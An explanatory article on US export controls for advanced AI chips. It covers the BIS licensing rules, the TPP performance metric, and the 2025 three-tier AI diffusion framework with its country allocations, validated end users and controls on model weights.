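# Country tiers and bilateral deals in US AI chip export policy

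## How US export controls on AI chips work

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. These are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors, that companies install by the thousand to train and run AI models. Anyone who wants to send them to certain countries, or to certain companies in any country, needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. BIS first imposed the restrictions on China in October 2022 and extended them a year later to other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In January 2025 it issued a rule that sorted all countries into three tiers and capped how many chips most of them could import. The government dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and settled access for the UAE and Saudi Arabia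 through separate agreements. In November 2026 BIS formally repealed the tiers and added a licence requirement for five more countries.

Most of the legal machinery stayed the same through these changes, and much of it is older than the chips.

### Why one country can control chips made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites section 1753 of the Act, which authorises the regulation of exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. BIS writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and can amend them without first publishing a draft for comment. This is partly why chip policy has been able to change so abruptly.

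The regulations cover everything inside the United States, American-made goods wherever they are, and foreign goods with more than a small share of controlled American content. An H100 does not fit easily into any of these categories. Nvidia designs it in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and it can then go to a server factory and on to a customer without entering the United States.

The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to a foreign-made item if the maker produced it directly from specified American technology or software, or with plant or equipment that itself derives from such technology. Chip designers depend on American design software, and the most advanced factories depend on American machines, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip.

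The rule also depends on a chip's destination, and BIS has expanded the destinations it covers in stages. In October 2022 the rule covered advanced chips bound for China and Macau. From November 2023 it covered chips bound for a much longer list of countries, and chips going anywhere if a party to the sale, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to all destinations, according to a client note from the law firm Covington. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it repealed the tiers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

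US jurisdiction over a chip means that the export regulations apply to it, not that the seller always needs a licence. It does require foreign factories to apply American law to their own customers. Under another rule of January 2025, which Covington also describes, a chip factory must presume that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre or finer technology is a controlled data-centre chip. The factory can set the presumption aside if, for instance, a designer on BIS's approved list certifies the chip's performance. It can also set it aside by packaging the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attesting that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

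Companies objected early to burdens of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records many comments warning that foreign manufacturers would start designing their products without American content. BIS responded by requiring exporters to print a controlled chip's classification on the invoice, so that foreign buyers would know it. This eases the paperwork but does little to address the concern, because the foreign direct product rule works only while foreign factories need American tools.

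### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needs a number to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. Since the rule of October 2023 the main one has been total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). These operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

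The H100 performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations per second as its datasheet counts them, with the factor of 2 already included. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed, so the product is the same; where the products differ, BIS uses the highest. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as large for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only dense calculations.

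The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

Buyers could get around a threshold for single chips by buying a larger number of smaller ones, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the same class as the H100 if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7, so BIS treats it like an H100. With the same TPP on 400 square millimetres, its density would be 5, which would put it in a lower class with lighter controls. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such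 as those in gaming computers, fall outside both classes as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

TPP can be added across chips, so regulators can also use it for a whole data centre or country. A thousand H100s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million, and dividing any total by 15,800 gives the number of H100-equivalents. This conversion is crude because TPP does not include memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because its arithmetic speed is the same, even though it has considerably more memory and runs large models faster.

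### How an exporter gets a licence

If a cloud company in Abu Dhabi ordered servers containing H100s in December 2023, a few weeks after the extended controls took effect, the seller had to work out before shipping whether it needed a licence and, if so, how likely it was to get one.

The first step in applying the controls was to classify the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. The H100's code is 3A090.a, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. A server that contains an H100 is classified as 4A090. A single controlled chip is enough to make the whole computer controlled. A commenter asked BIS to exempt ordinary computers with only one such chip, but BIS refused because sellers could then have avoided the control by building chips into larger products.

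The next step was to check the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups based on how much it trusts them and what risks it sees. Group A includes partners, with subgroups such as A:5 and A:6. Group D includes countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear weapons, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. A country can be in several groups at once. In January 2025, Covington counted 23 countries in D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

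Saudi Arabia and the UAE both appear under D:3 and D:4 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011), more than a decade before the chip controls, and so do Qatar and Oman. For most goods the effect of those two groups is modest: they restrict the use of licence exceptions, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). For advanced AI chips it became much larger in 2023, when BIS required a licence for every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for instance, stood in both D:4 and A:6 and so stayed outside the requirement. The Abu Dhabi order fell under it. (The UAE has since changed groups. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took it out of D:3 and D:4 and placed it in A:5, although advanced chips may still go only to approved entities there, as Morgan Lewis'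 *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out.)

The seller also has to check who will receive the servers and how they will be used. Sales to foreign companies on BIS's Entity List need a licence even for goods that others can buy freely. Certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or supercomputers in China, also require a licence. For chips, BIS added a headquarters test in 2023. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even if the data centre is in a country with no licence requirement. Some exporters later doubted whether this test still applied after the tiers collapsed. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

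A seller that needs a licence may still find a licence exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. In 2023 BIS created one for the lower class of chips and for powerful chips outside the data-centre market. A seller could use it for the UAE with a written purchase order and no military buyer or use. For China it also had to notify BIS and wait 25 days for a possible objection. H100s did not qualify, so the seller in the example had to apply for an individual licence. (The tier rule later gave large buyers another route, as validated end users whom BIS approves in advance.)

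BIS reviews an application from a published starting point. Under a presumption of approval it expects to grant the licence unless it finds a reason not to, and under a presumption of denial the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal. Case-by-case review leans neither way. From November 2023 the outcome for a data-centre chip like the H100 depended mainly on two places:

| Location of the data centre | Headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent | Licence needed? | Starting point |
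|---|---|---|---|
| Macau or an arms-embargoed country (D:5) | Anywhere | Yes | Denial |
| Another country in D:1 or D:4, outside A:5 and A:6 | Outside Macau and D:5 | Yes | Approval |
| Another country in D:1 or D:4, outside A:5 and A:6 | Macau or D:5 | Yes | Denial |
| Any other country | Outside Macau and D:5 | No, unless the end user or end use required one | None |
| Any other country | Macau or D:5 | Yes | Denial |

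An Emirati cloud company could therefore expect its H100s, after a wait. The Abu Dhabi subsidiary of a Chinese company could expect a refusal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its default approach to reviewing licence applications without changing which chips or countries the controls cover. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200s and less advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but kept the licence requirement.

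### From China to the Gulf, 2022 to 2023

The controls of 7 October 2022 targeted only China. BIS wrote that China wanted advanced chips to build AI models and supercomputers that would help it design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and extend surveillance of its own population. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", civilian companies and laboratories share technology with the armed forces. BIS thought this had made it much harder to tell which purchases were civilian, so it controlled chips for the whole country instead of only for military buyers. A performance threshold classifies chips by what they can do, so regulators do not have to judge whether each customer is civilian.

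The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant submissions on the 2022 rule and answered them in the text of the 2023 rule. One commenter argued that Chinese military systems run mostly on older chips that China makes itself, and that China could eventually make better ones, at a cost. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons, but maintained that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers that help to design them, do need advanced chips. Another commenter said the controls had significantly boosted Chinese suppliers. BIS accepted that this might happen, but said it had targeted key items that China did not yet make at home. Neither reply shows that the controls would work for long, because neither settles how quickly China could build substitutes.

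By October 2023 BIS had found two weaknesses in its chip controls. First, some chips below the original limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones, so BIS rewrote the thresholds. Second, Chinese companies could get access to controlled chips through other countries. BIS cited credible press and other public reports that Chinese companies were buying these chips through foreign subsidiaries, and were using and running data centres outside China that contained them. It also feared transshipment, in which a buyer in a third country receives chips lawfully and passes them on to China. All of these practices are usually called diversion. BIS said it was most concerned about third countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

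To counter transshipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for exports to D:1 and D:4 countries, which let it review each buyer before the chips were shipped. It used the headquarters test to cover foreign subsidiaries, because it feared that Chinese companies would otherwise set up their own cloud servers abroad and continue training models there. Renting was harder to control, because a Chinese company can use chips in someone else's data centre over the internet without receiving a shipment. In 2023 BIS only asked cloud companies for comments on possible rules, such as a duty to check who their customers are. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) imposed a licence requirement for large-scale remote access.

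The new controls took effect on 17 November 2023 and required licences for Gulf purchases. The country groups were a rough proxy for the danger. BIS acknowledged in the rule that countries were in D:1 and D:4 because of concerns about national security or missile proliferation, and it had drawn up both lists long before AI chips were a concern. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in D:4, the missile list, so a data centre in Riyadh needed a licence to import H100s. A data centre in Malaysia with a non-Chinese owner generally did not, although BIS would name Malaysia in November 2026 as posing an unacceptable risk of diversion.

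Under the 2023 rule, BIS could examine each chip order from the Gulf states, delay it or attach conditions, but it started from a presumption of approval. The rule did not limit the total number of chips a country could buy.

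## How the January 2025 rule sorted countries

The January 2025 rule added a limit on the quantity of AI chips exported to most of the world. Earlier rules had kept even small numbers of chips from the armed forces and intelligence services of certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the new concern was clusters of chips large enough to train the most advanced AI models. BIS wanted those clusters in places where it saw little risk that chips or models would reach China or another arms-embargoed country. In the BIS press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said more directly that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied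 countries.

Officials also wanted a standard procedure for granting licences, because they thought negotiating with each country separately was too slow. The UAE, for example, had obtained some of its chip licences only after months of negotiation, according to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

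### The three groups

BIS first required a licence to send H100-class chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different groups of countries. The press and other commentators call these groups "tiers". The rule itself refers to destinations in "paragraph (a)" of a supplement, to arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and to all other destinations.

Paragraph (a) lists the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

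| Common name | Members | Licence needed for H100-class chips? | BIS's starting point for an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | The United States and the 18 partners | No, if the buyer also has its headquarters in the first tier and signs a certification | Approval |
| Second tier | All countries in neither of the other groups | Yes, except for small orders and approved data centres | Approval up to the country allocation, denial beyond it |
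| Third tier | Arms-embargoed countries (D:5) and Macau | Yes | Denial |

Little changed for buyers in the first tier. Each had to certify once that it would get permission from BIS before passing the chips to companies based or located outside the tier. It also had to promise not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

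The rule divided the European Union's single market. A German company would have needed BIS's permission to move H100s from Frankfurt to its own subsidiary in Warsaw, because Poland was in the second tier.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the second tier had about 120 countries, but subtracting the first and third tiers from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves about 150. BIS would presume approval of exports to each country until the chips licensed to it reached its allocation, roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. After that, BIS would apply a "policy of denial". On paper, this was harsher than the presumption of denial for China, which an applicant can try to overcome. However, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, treats the two as the same.

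The third tier kept the existing policy for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Gibson Dunn's list of these countries includes Cyprus, an EU member.

### A company's headquarters and its data centre

Since 2023, BIS had looked at a buyer's headquarters to restrict sales to companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The 2025 rule applied a headquarters test to all buyers. To buy chips without a licence under the first-tier exception, a company needed its data centre and headquarters to be in the first tier. Any ultimate parent company had to be headquartered there too.

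Under the exception, a French cloud company could buy H100s for a site in France without a licence, but its supplier would have to apply for one to send chips to a site in India. Because the company is based in France, a first-tier country, it could apply to become a universal validated end user. That status, open only to companies based in the first tier, would let it build in most countries on a single approval.

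Under the January 2025 rule, a supplier would need a licence to deliver H100s to an Indian cloud company's data centre in France, because the company is headquartered in India, even though France is a qualifying location. A French subsidiary would face the same requirement, since its ultimate parent would still be Indian. The 2023 rules did not require a licence for this delivery. The company could apply to become a national validated end user, but that status covers one country at a time.

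It is not entirely clear how BIS would have treated the licence applications, because two clauses in the regulatory text overlap. The text is reproduced as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The first clause sets a presumption of approval, with no mention of a cap, for chips going to a first-tier country or a company based in one. The second sets a presumption of approval only up to the country allocation for chips going to a second-tier country or a company based in one. The French company in India and the Indian company in France each fit both clauses.

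*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a question-and-answer page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), resolves the first case. Any chips licensed to a company without validated status would have counted against the host country's allocation, so the French company would have used up part of India's. That answer does not settle the Indian company's case, because the host country would be France, and BIS's explanation of the rule gives allocations only to countries outside the first tier. The most natural reading is that BIS would have presumed approval without a cap, but the text does not state this explicitly.

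### How BIS chose the 18 partners

BIS gave two criteria for the list. A listed country's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. The country also had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet from the same day, gives much the same description. But when BIS used the list again for AI models later in the same document, it described the second criterion differently, referring to "significant economic benefits" instead of common security interests.

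The result is hard to match with these criteria. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier, while 16 were in the second and Cyprus was in the third. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the second tier, including Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. (The Carnegie Endowment's figure of almost two dozen is slightly too high.) Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland were also in the second tier, with the same default allocation as Yemen. Several of the governments left out of the first tier protested.

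Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the first tier in *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) as the English-speaking countries that share intelligence with the United States, close Western allies, and the countries that matter most in making chips: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This describes the members well enough, although BIS's criteria do not mention chipmaking, but it does not explain why other close allies are missing. Harithas suggested that there was also an unofficial filter: the United States wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely resembled its own. Gibson Dunn took a similar view, that in American eyes the second-tier governments had all failed to adopt chip controls like those of the first tier.

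This is probably part of the answer. EU members all apply the same regulation on exports of goods with military uses, but national authorities issue the licences and enforce the rules, so US officials could reasonably trust some of them more than others. But BIS did not publish an assessment of any country, so an outsider cannot tell why Spain was on the list and Portugal was not, or what Portugal would have had to change. Harithas attributes Switzerland's exclusion to its tradition of neutrality, but Ireland is also militarily neutral and was on the list.

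The second criterion does little better. It might exclude a small country with hardly any AI industry, but it is hard to see how it would exclude Israel, which has a large technology sector and close military ties with the United States. The 2023 licence requirement had not covered exports to Israel, yet the new rule gave Israel the same default cap as Saudi Arabia.

A simpler reading, based on Sullivan's statement, is that the list named the countries where the United States was content to have frontier models trained. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Harithas, the first tier already had more than three-quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity, and the United States alone had more than half. On this reading, BIS could leave a country out without finding it untrustworthy, simply because it saw no strong reason to let that country build without limit.

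The rule set out no process for a second-tier country to join the first tier. Its government could give the United States assurances on chip security, and BIS could then list the country in paragraph (b) of the same supplement and raise its allocation by up to 100%. Paragraph (b) was empty when BIS published the rule and still empty in July 2025, according to the copy of the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

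### The control on model weights

A company that cannot buy enough chips to train an advanced model might try to obtain the weights of a finished one. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. They are stored as files, so a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards, including those that stop it from helping with weapons. For these reasons, BIS added a control on weights to the rule, under the new code 4E091.

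The control covered "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least $10^{26}$ mathematical operations. BIS used computation as a rough proxy for ability. It judged that controls on smaller models would be useless, because their weights were already stored around the world. The rule includes a worked example for a simple network with $N$ weights that trains on $D$ pieces of data:

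$$\text{operations} = 6 \times N \times D$$

For a model with $N$ weights, each piece of training data takes $2N$ operations to pass forward through the network and $4N$ to pass back through it, when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A model with one trillion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of data. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model met the threshold in January 2025.

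The counting rules made it harder for developers to divide up the work to stay under the threshold. Later fine-tuning counted toward the total. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model was closed, those used to train it.

BIS used the same 18 partners and the United States to decide who could receive the weights, but a company's headquarters mattered more than the location of its data centre. An American developer could store a controlled model in the French company's data centre in India without a licence, provided the site met BIS's security standards. It would need a licence to use the Indian company's data centre in France, and BIS would presume denial. BIS said it was this strict because a single leak could do extreme harm and nobody could reverse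 it.

The control also applied to the weights of models trained outside the United States, if the models were above the threshold and trained on controlled chips. This followed the same reasoning that BIS uses for chips made in Taiwan. Gibson Dunn called the provision's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it or that foreign developers would even learn of it. For training inside the United States, BIS warned cloud companies to be careful when they trained a model above the threshold for a customer whose parent was based outside the first tier, since the customer might send the weights to the parent's country.

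BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. It judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also exempted any closed model that took less computation to train than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved.

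Harithas thought this created a perverse incentive, because a developer in a second-tier country could escape the control by publishing its model weights, which would also make them available to China. He expected the rule to push such countries towards open models, a field in which Chinese developers were already prominent. The incentive was real but still remote in early 2025, because it would affect only a developer with enough chips to pass a threshold that nobody had yet reached.

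### The timetable

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and it took legal effect the same day. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 15 January. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, which was also the last day for public comments. Shipments in transit on 15 May could continue under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June. Data-centre operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the most demanding security standards, including those for storing model weights.

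Companies could use the new licence exceptions immediately, and BIS counted licensed chips against each country's allocation from 1 January 2025. A second-tier country could therefore use up part of its allocation months before anyone had to comply with the rule. Compliance was never required, because in May BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

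## How the caps, exemptions and approved data centres worked

If BIS had enforced the January 2025 rule, H100-class chips could have reached a second-tier country in four main ways. A buyer could place a small order without a licence. For a larger order, it could apply for a licence, and BIS would count the chips against the country's allocation. A company that wanted to keep expanding could seek approval as a national validated end user, a status that covered its data centres in one country. An American or allied cloud company could also build a data centre there as a universal validated end user and rent out the computing power.

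BIS wrote most of the limits in total processing performance (TPP), with figures such as 633 million and 5,064 million. These are exactly 40,000 and 320,000 times 15,825, roughly the TPP of one H100, so BIS probably chose numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP.

### Small orders

Each buyer outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. These chips did not count against the country's allocation. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell into this category, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

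The Bureau of Industry and Security described such quantities as well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. A rough calculation bears this out. With 16-bit numbers, a stock of chips can perform at most TPP ÷ 16 trillion operations per second. Training never keeps the chips fully busy, so suppose it reaches 40% of that speed. The time needed to pass the rule's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is then

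$$\text{days} = \frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times \dfrac{\text{TPP}}{16} \times 10^{12} \times 86{,}400}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For 26.9 million TPP the answer is about 1,700 days, or nearly five years.

To stop buyers from splitting a large order among subsidiaries or suppliers, BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, and counted shipments from all sellers together. The buyer had to certify that it had not yet reached the limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and could not use the exception to sell through distributors. Only first-tier owners could count the chips against the limit of whoever would operate them. A German company that owned servers at a Kenyan university, for example, could have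 used the university's limit instead of its own.

BIS did not limit how many buyers in one country could use the exception. Thirty unrelated companies could together have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than the country's three-year allocation.

The exception could help or burden buyers, depending on their country. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any chip of this kind, so Harithas counted them among the possible beneficiaries. For a Polish university, which had not needed a licence before, the exception meant new paperwork and a cap.

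### The country allocation

For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. That many H100s would have cost roughly $1.25 billion at the prices of the time, according to Harithas. The allocation covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The regulatory text, as AGORA reproduces it, counts licences cumulatively from 2025, although one sentence in BIS's explanation of the rule refers to chips licensed "in a given calendar year", which might suggest a new allocation each year. A country that used its full allocation in the first year would have had to wait until 2028, and BIS had not decided what would happen then. It planned to review later allocations annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

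Like small orders, chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count towards the caps, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out. A supply-chain exception also let private companies, but not government-controlled ones, receive controlled chips without a licence in order to develop, build or store products containing them, as long as the final customers were outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A server factory in Malaysia could therefore have handled far more than 50,000 H100s without using any of Malaysia's allocation. It could not have used them to train a model, and it would have had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving.

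BIS also tried to stop companies from reserving allocation they might never use. Every application had to include a purchase order, although the order could depend on approval of the licence. Licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four. BIS promised to publish running totals on its website.

A country such as Poland could fill its allocation with three orders. Suppose that in 2025 BIS licenses 20,000 H100s for a Polish cloud company. Their combined TPP is 316 million, which leaves 474 million of Poland's allocation. In 2026 a telecoms company obtains a licence for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At about 35,900 TPP each, they use 359 million and leave 115 million. In 2027 a bank orders 3,000 of the still newer GB300s, which at about 59,900 TPP each would use 180 million. Poland has room for only about 1,900 of them, and BIS would apply its policy of denial to the rest.

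The bank could still import about 450 GB300s a year under the small-order exception, or it could wait for old chips to leave service, because the allocation was a limit on the installed stock. BIS stated that chips would stop counting if they failed or if their owners lost, resold or moved them. If the cloud company scrapped 5,000 of its H100s, that would free 79 million TPP, and the bank's whole order would fit. It is less clear how this would have worked in practice, because BIS meant to track the allocation through licences and purchase orders, which would not show that somebody had scrapped a chip.

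### Government assurances

The Polish government could also have asked for a larger allocation. If it had given the United States satisfactory assurances that it would protect advanced chips, BIS could have as much as doubled the limit, to 1,580 million TPP, or about 100,000 H100s. In the example above, the full increase would have left room for the bank's order and about 12,000 more GB300s.

The regulation required a government to commit to protecting the chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests", but gave little detail about what it had to promise. The White House described the arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts with those of the United States. Clean energy has no obvious connection to diversion, so the administration seems to have wanted room to bargain over other matters too. The words "up to"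 gave the United States similar room, because BIS could grant a smaller increase.

A company could start the process. BIS asked exporters seeking a licence beyond the existing limit to name the foreign officials with whom American officials should discuss assurances. A data-centre company in Warsaw, for example, therefore had a reason to lobby its government to negotiate with Washington.

Assurances also affected companies that sought validated status, but the regulation was inconsistent about whether assurances were required. BIS wrote in the section on applications that the United States "may" seek assurances before it approved a national validated end user, but in the conditions for approval it required an arrangement between the two governments. Harithas wrote that BIS strongly encouraged assurances. If BIS had applied the stricter passage, no second-tier company could have obtained national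 status until its government reached an agreement with the United States. Either government could later end the arrangement, and BIS could then revoke the status of national validated end users and stop universal ones from operating in the country.

### National validated end users

The approved data centre dates from October 2024, when BIS extended its validated end-user programme to data centres in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under arms embargoes. The eligible countries then included the Gulf states. Until then, the programme had covered companies in China and India, letting approved ones receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence each time. A data centre had to meet demanding security requirements once, at the start, and American exporters could then ship to it under a general authorisation, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License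 Exception Expanded* explains.

Three months later, BIS split this programme into national and universal versions and set computing limits for each. One company may own a data centre's building while a second owns the chips and a third runs them, so BIS also specified that the chips' owner had to apply. If another company operated the chips, that company needed validated status too.

For each national validated end user, BIS set a limit that rose over time:

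| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
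| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the total a company could have installed at that time, including chips from earlier quarters. A company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could therefore have added 20,000 in the next quarter, not 120,000.

BIS based the limits on the size of the clusters that developers would need to train the most advanced models. It estimated how fast those clusters would grow over three years and set the limits about 12 months, or "one generation", behind. If its forecast was right, a company could build on a large scale but would stay about a year behind the leaders. BIS did not publish the forecast in the rule. The limit rose by 170% during 2026 and then by less than a fifth in 2027. If the largest clusters had kept growing at the earlier pace, the gap would have widened.

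Chips imported under validated status did not count against the country allocation, and BIS could approve several companies in the same country. Five approved companies could together have brought 1.6 million H100-equivalents into a country by 2027, more than thirty times its allocation. A company could also seek approval in several countries and receive a separate limit in each. The allocation of 50,000 H100s, which commentators often call the "country cap", therefore limited only what companies could import under ordinary licences. BIS acknowledged that it hoped the low allocation would push companies to qualify for validated status.

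But BIS controlled the approvals. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would examine each application, according to Harithas, and BIS could impose extra requirements depending on the risks it saw in the country. It gave no deadline for a decision.

### Universal validated end users

Universal status was the single approval open to companies based in the first tier. BIS committed to deciding complete applications for it within 30 days, "as appropriate", and to adding no conditions beyond the published ones. After approval, the company only had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site and 60 days before it moved chips between countries under its authorisation.

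BIS limited universal validated end users by proportion instead of by a fixed amount. Each company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. BIS measured each share against the total processing performance (TPP) of all the controlled chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

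An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 in second-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of those countries. It would have needed sites in at least four second-tier countries to use the full 250,000, because three could have held only 210,000. A French company of the same size would have faced the same second-tier limits but would not have had to keep half its chips at home.

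The company could raise these limits by growing, but a small increase in one country required much more growth elsewhere. Suppose it already had 70,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and wanted 10,000 more. For 80,000 to be 7% of its total, the total would have to rise to about 1,143,000. The company would have to install about 133,000 H100-equivalents outside Malaysia to add 10,000 there.

Oracle, the American software and cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas expected to push Oracle over the 7% limit. It could have restored the balance by expanding in first-tier countries, but that would have required large new investments it had not planned.

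The percentage limits favoured the largest companies. Under the 7% limit for any one second-tier country, a small American cloud company with 50,000 H100-equivalents could have placed only 3,500 there, about what two buyers could import in a year as small orders. A local company with national status could have had 320,000 there by 2027. A universal validated end user would have needed nearly 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide to match that. First-tier companies could also apply for national status, and a small one might well have preferred it.

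The White House expected the 7% limit to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". A company would need at least about three million H100-equivalents to reach that number in a single country, though one with a million could reach it across several countries.

### How few newer chips the limits allowed

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), except for the proportions that applied to universal validated end users. A newer chip has a higher TPP, so it uses up more of a limit. Harithas used figures from SemiAnalysis to convert the main limits into numbers of chips from Nvidia's next two generations. The row for a doubled allocation is derived from the same figures.

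| Limit | Million TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 740 | 450 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation with full assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,400 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 140,700 | 84,400 |

Harithas extended the calculation to 2027, using an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, the country allocation would have covered only about 6,400 of that year's best chips, though actual chips could have been faster or slower.

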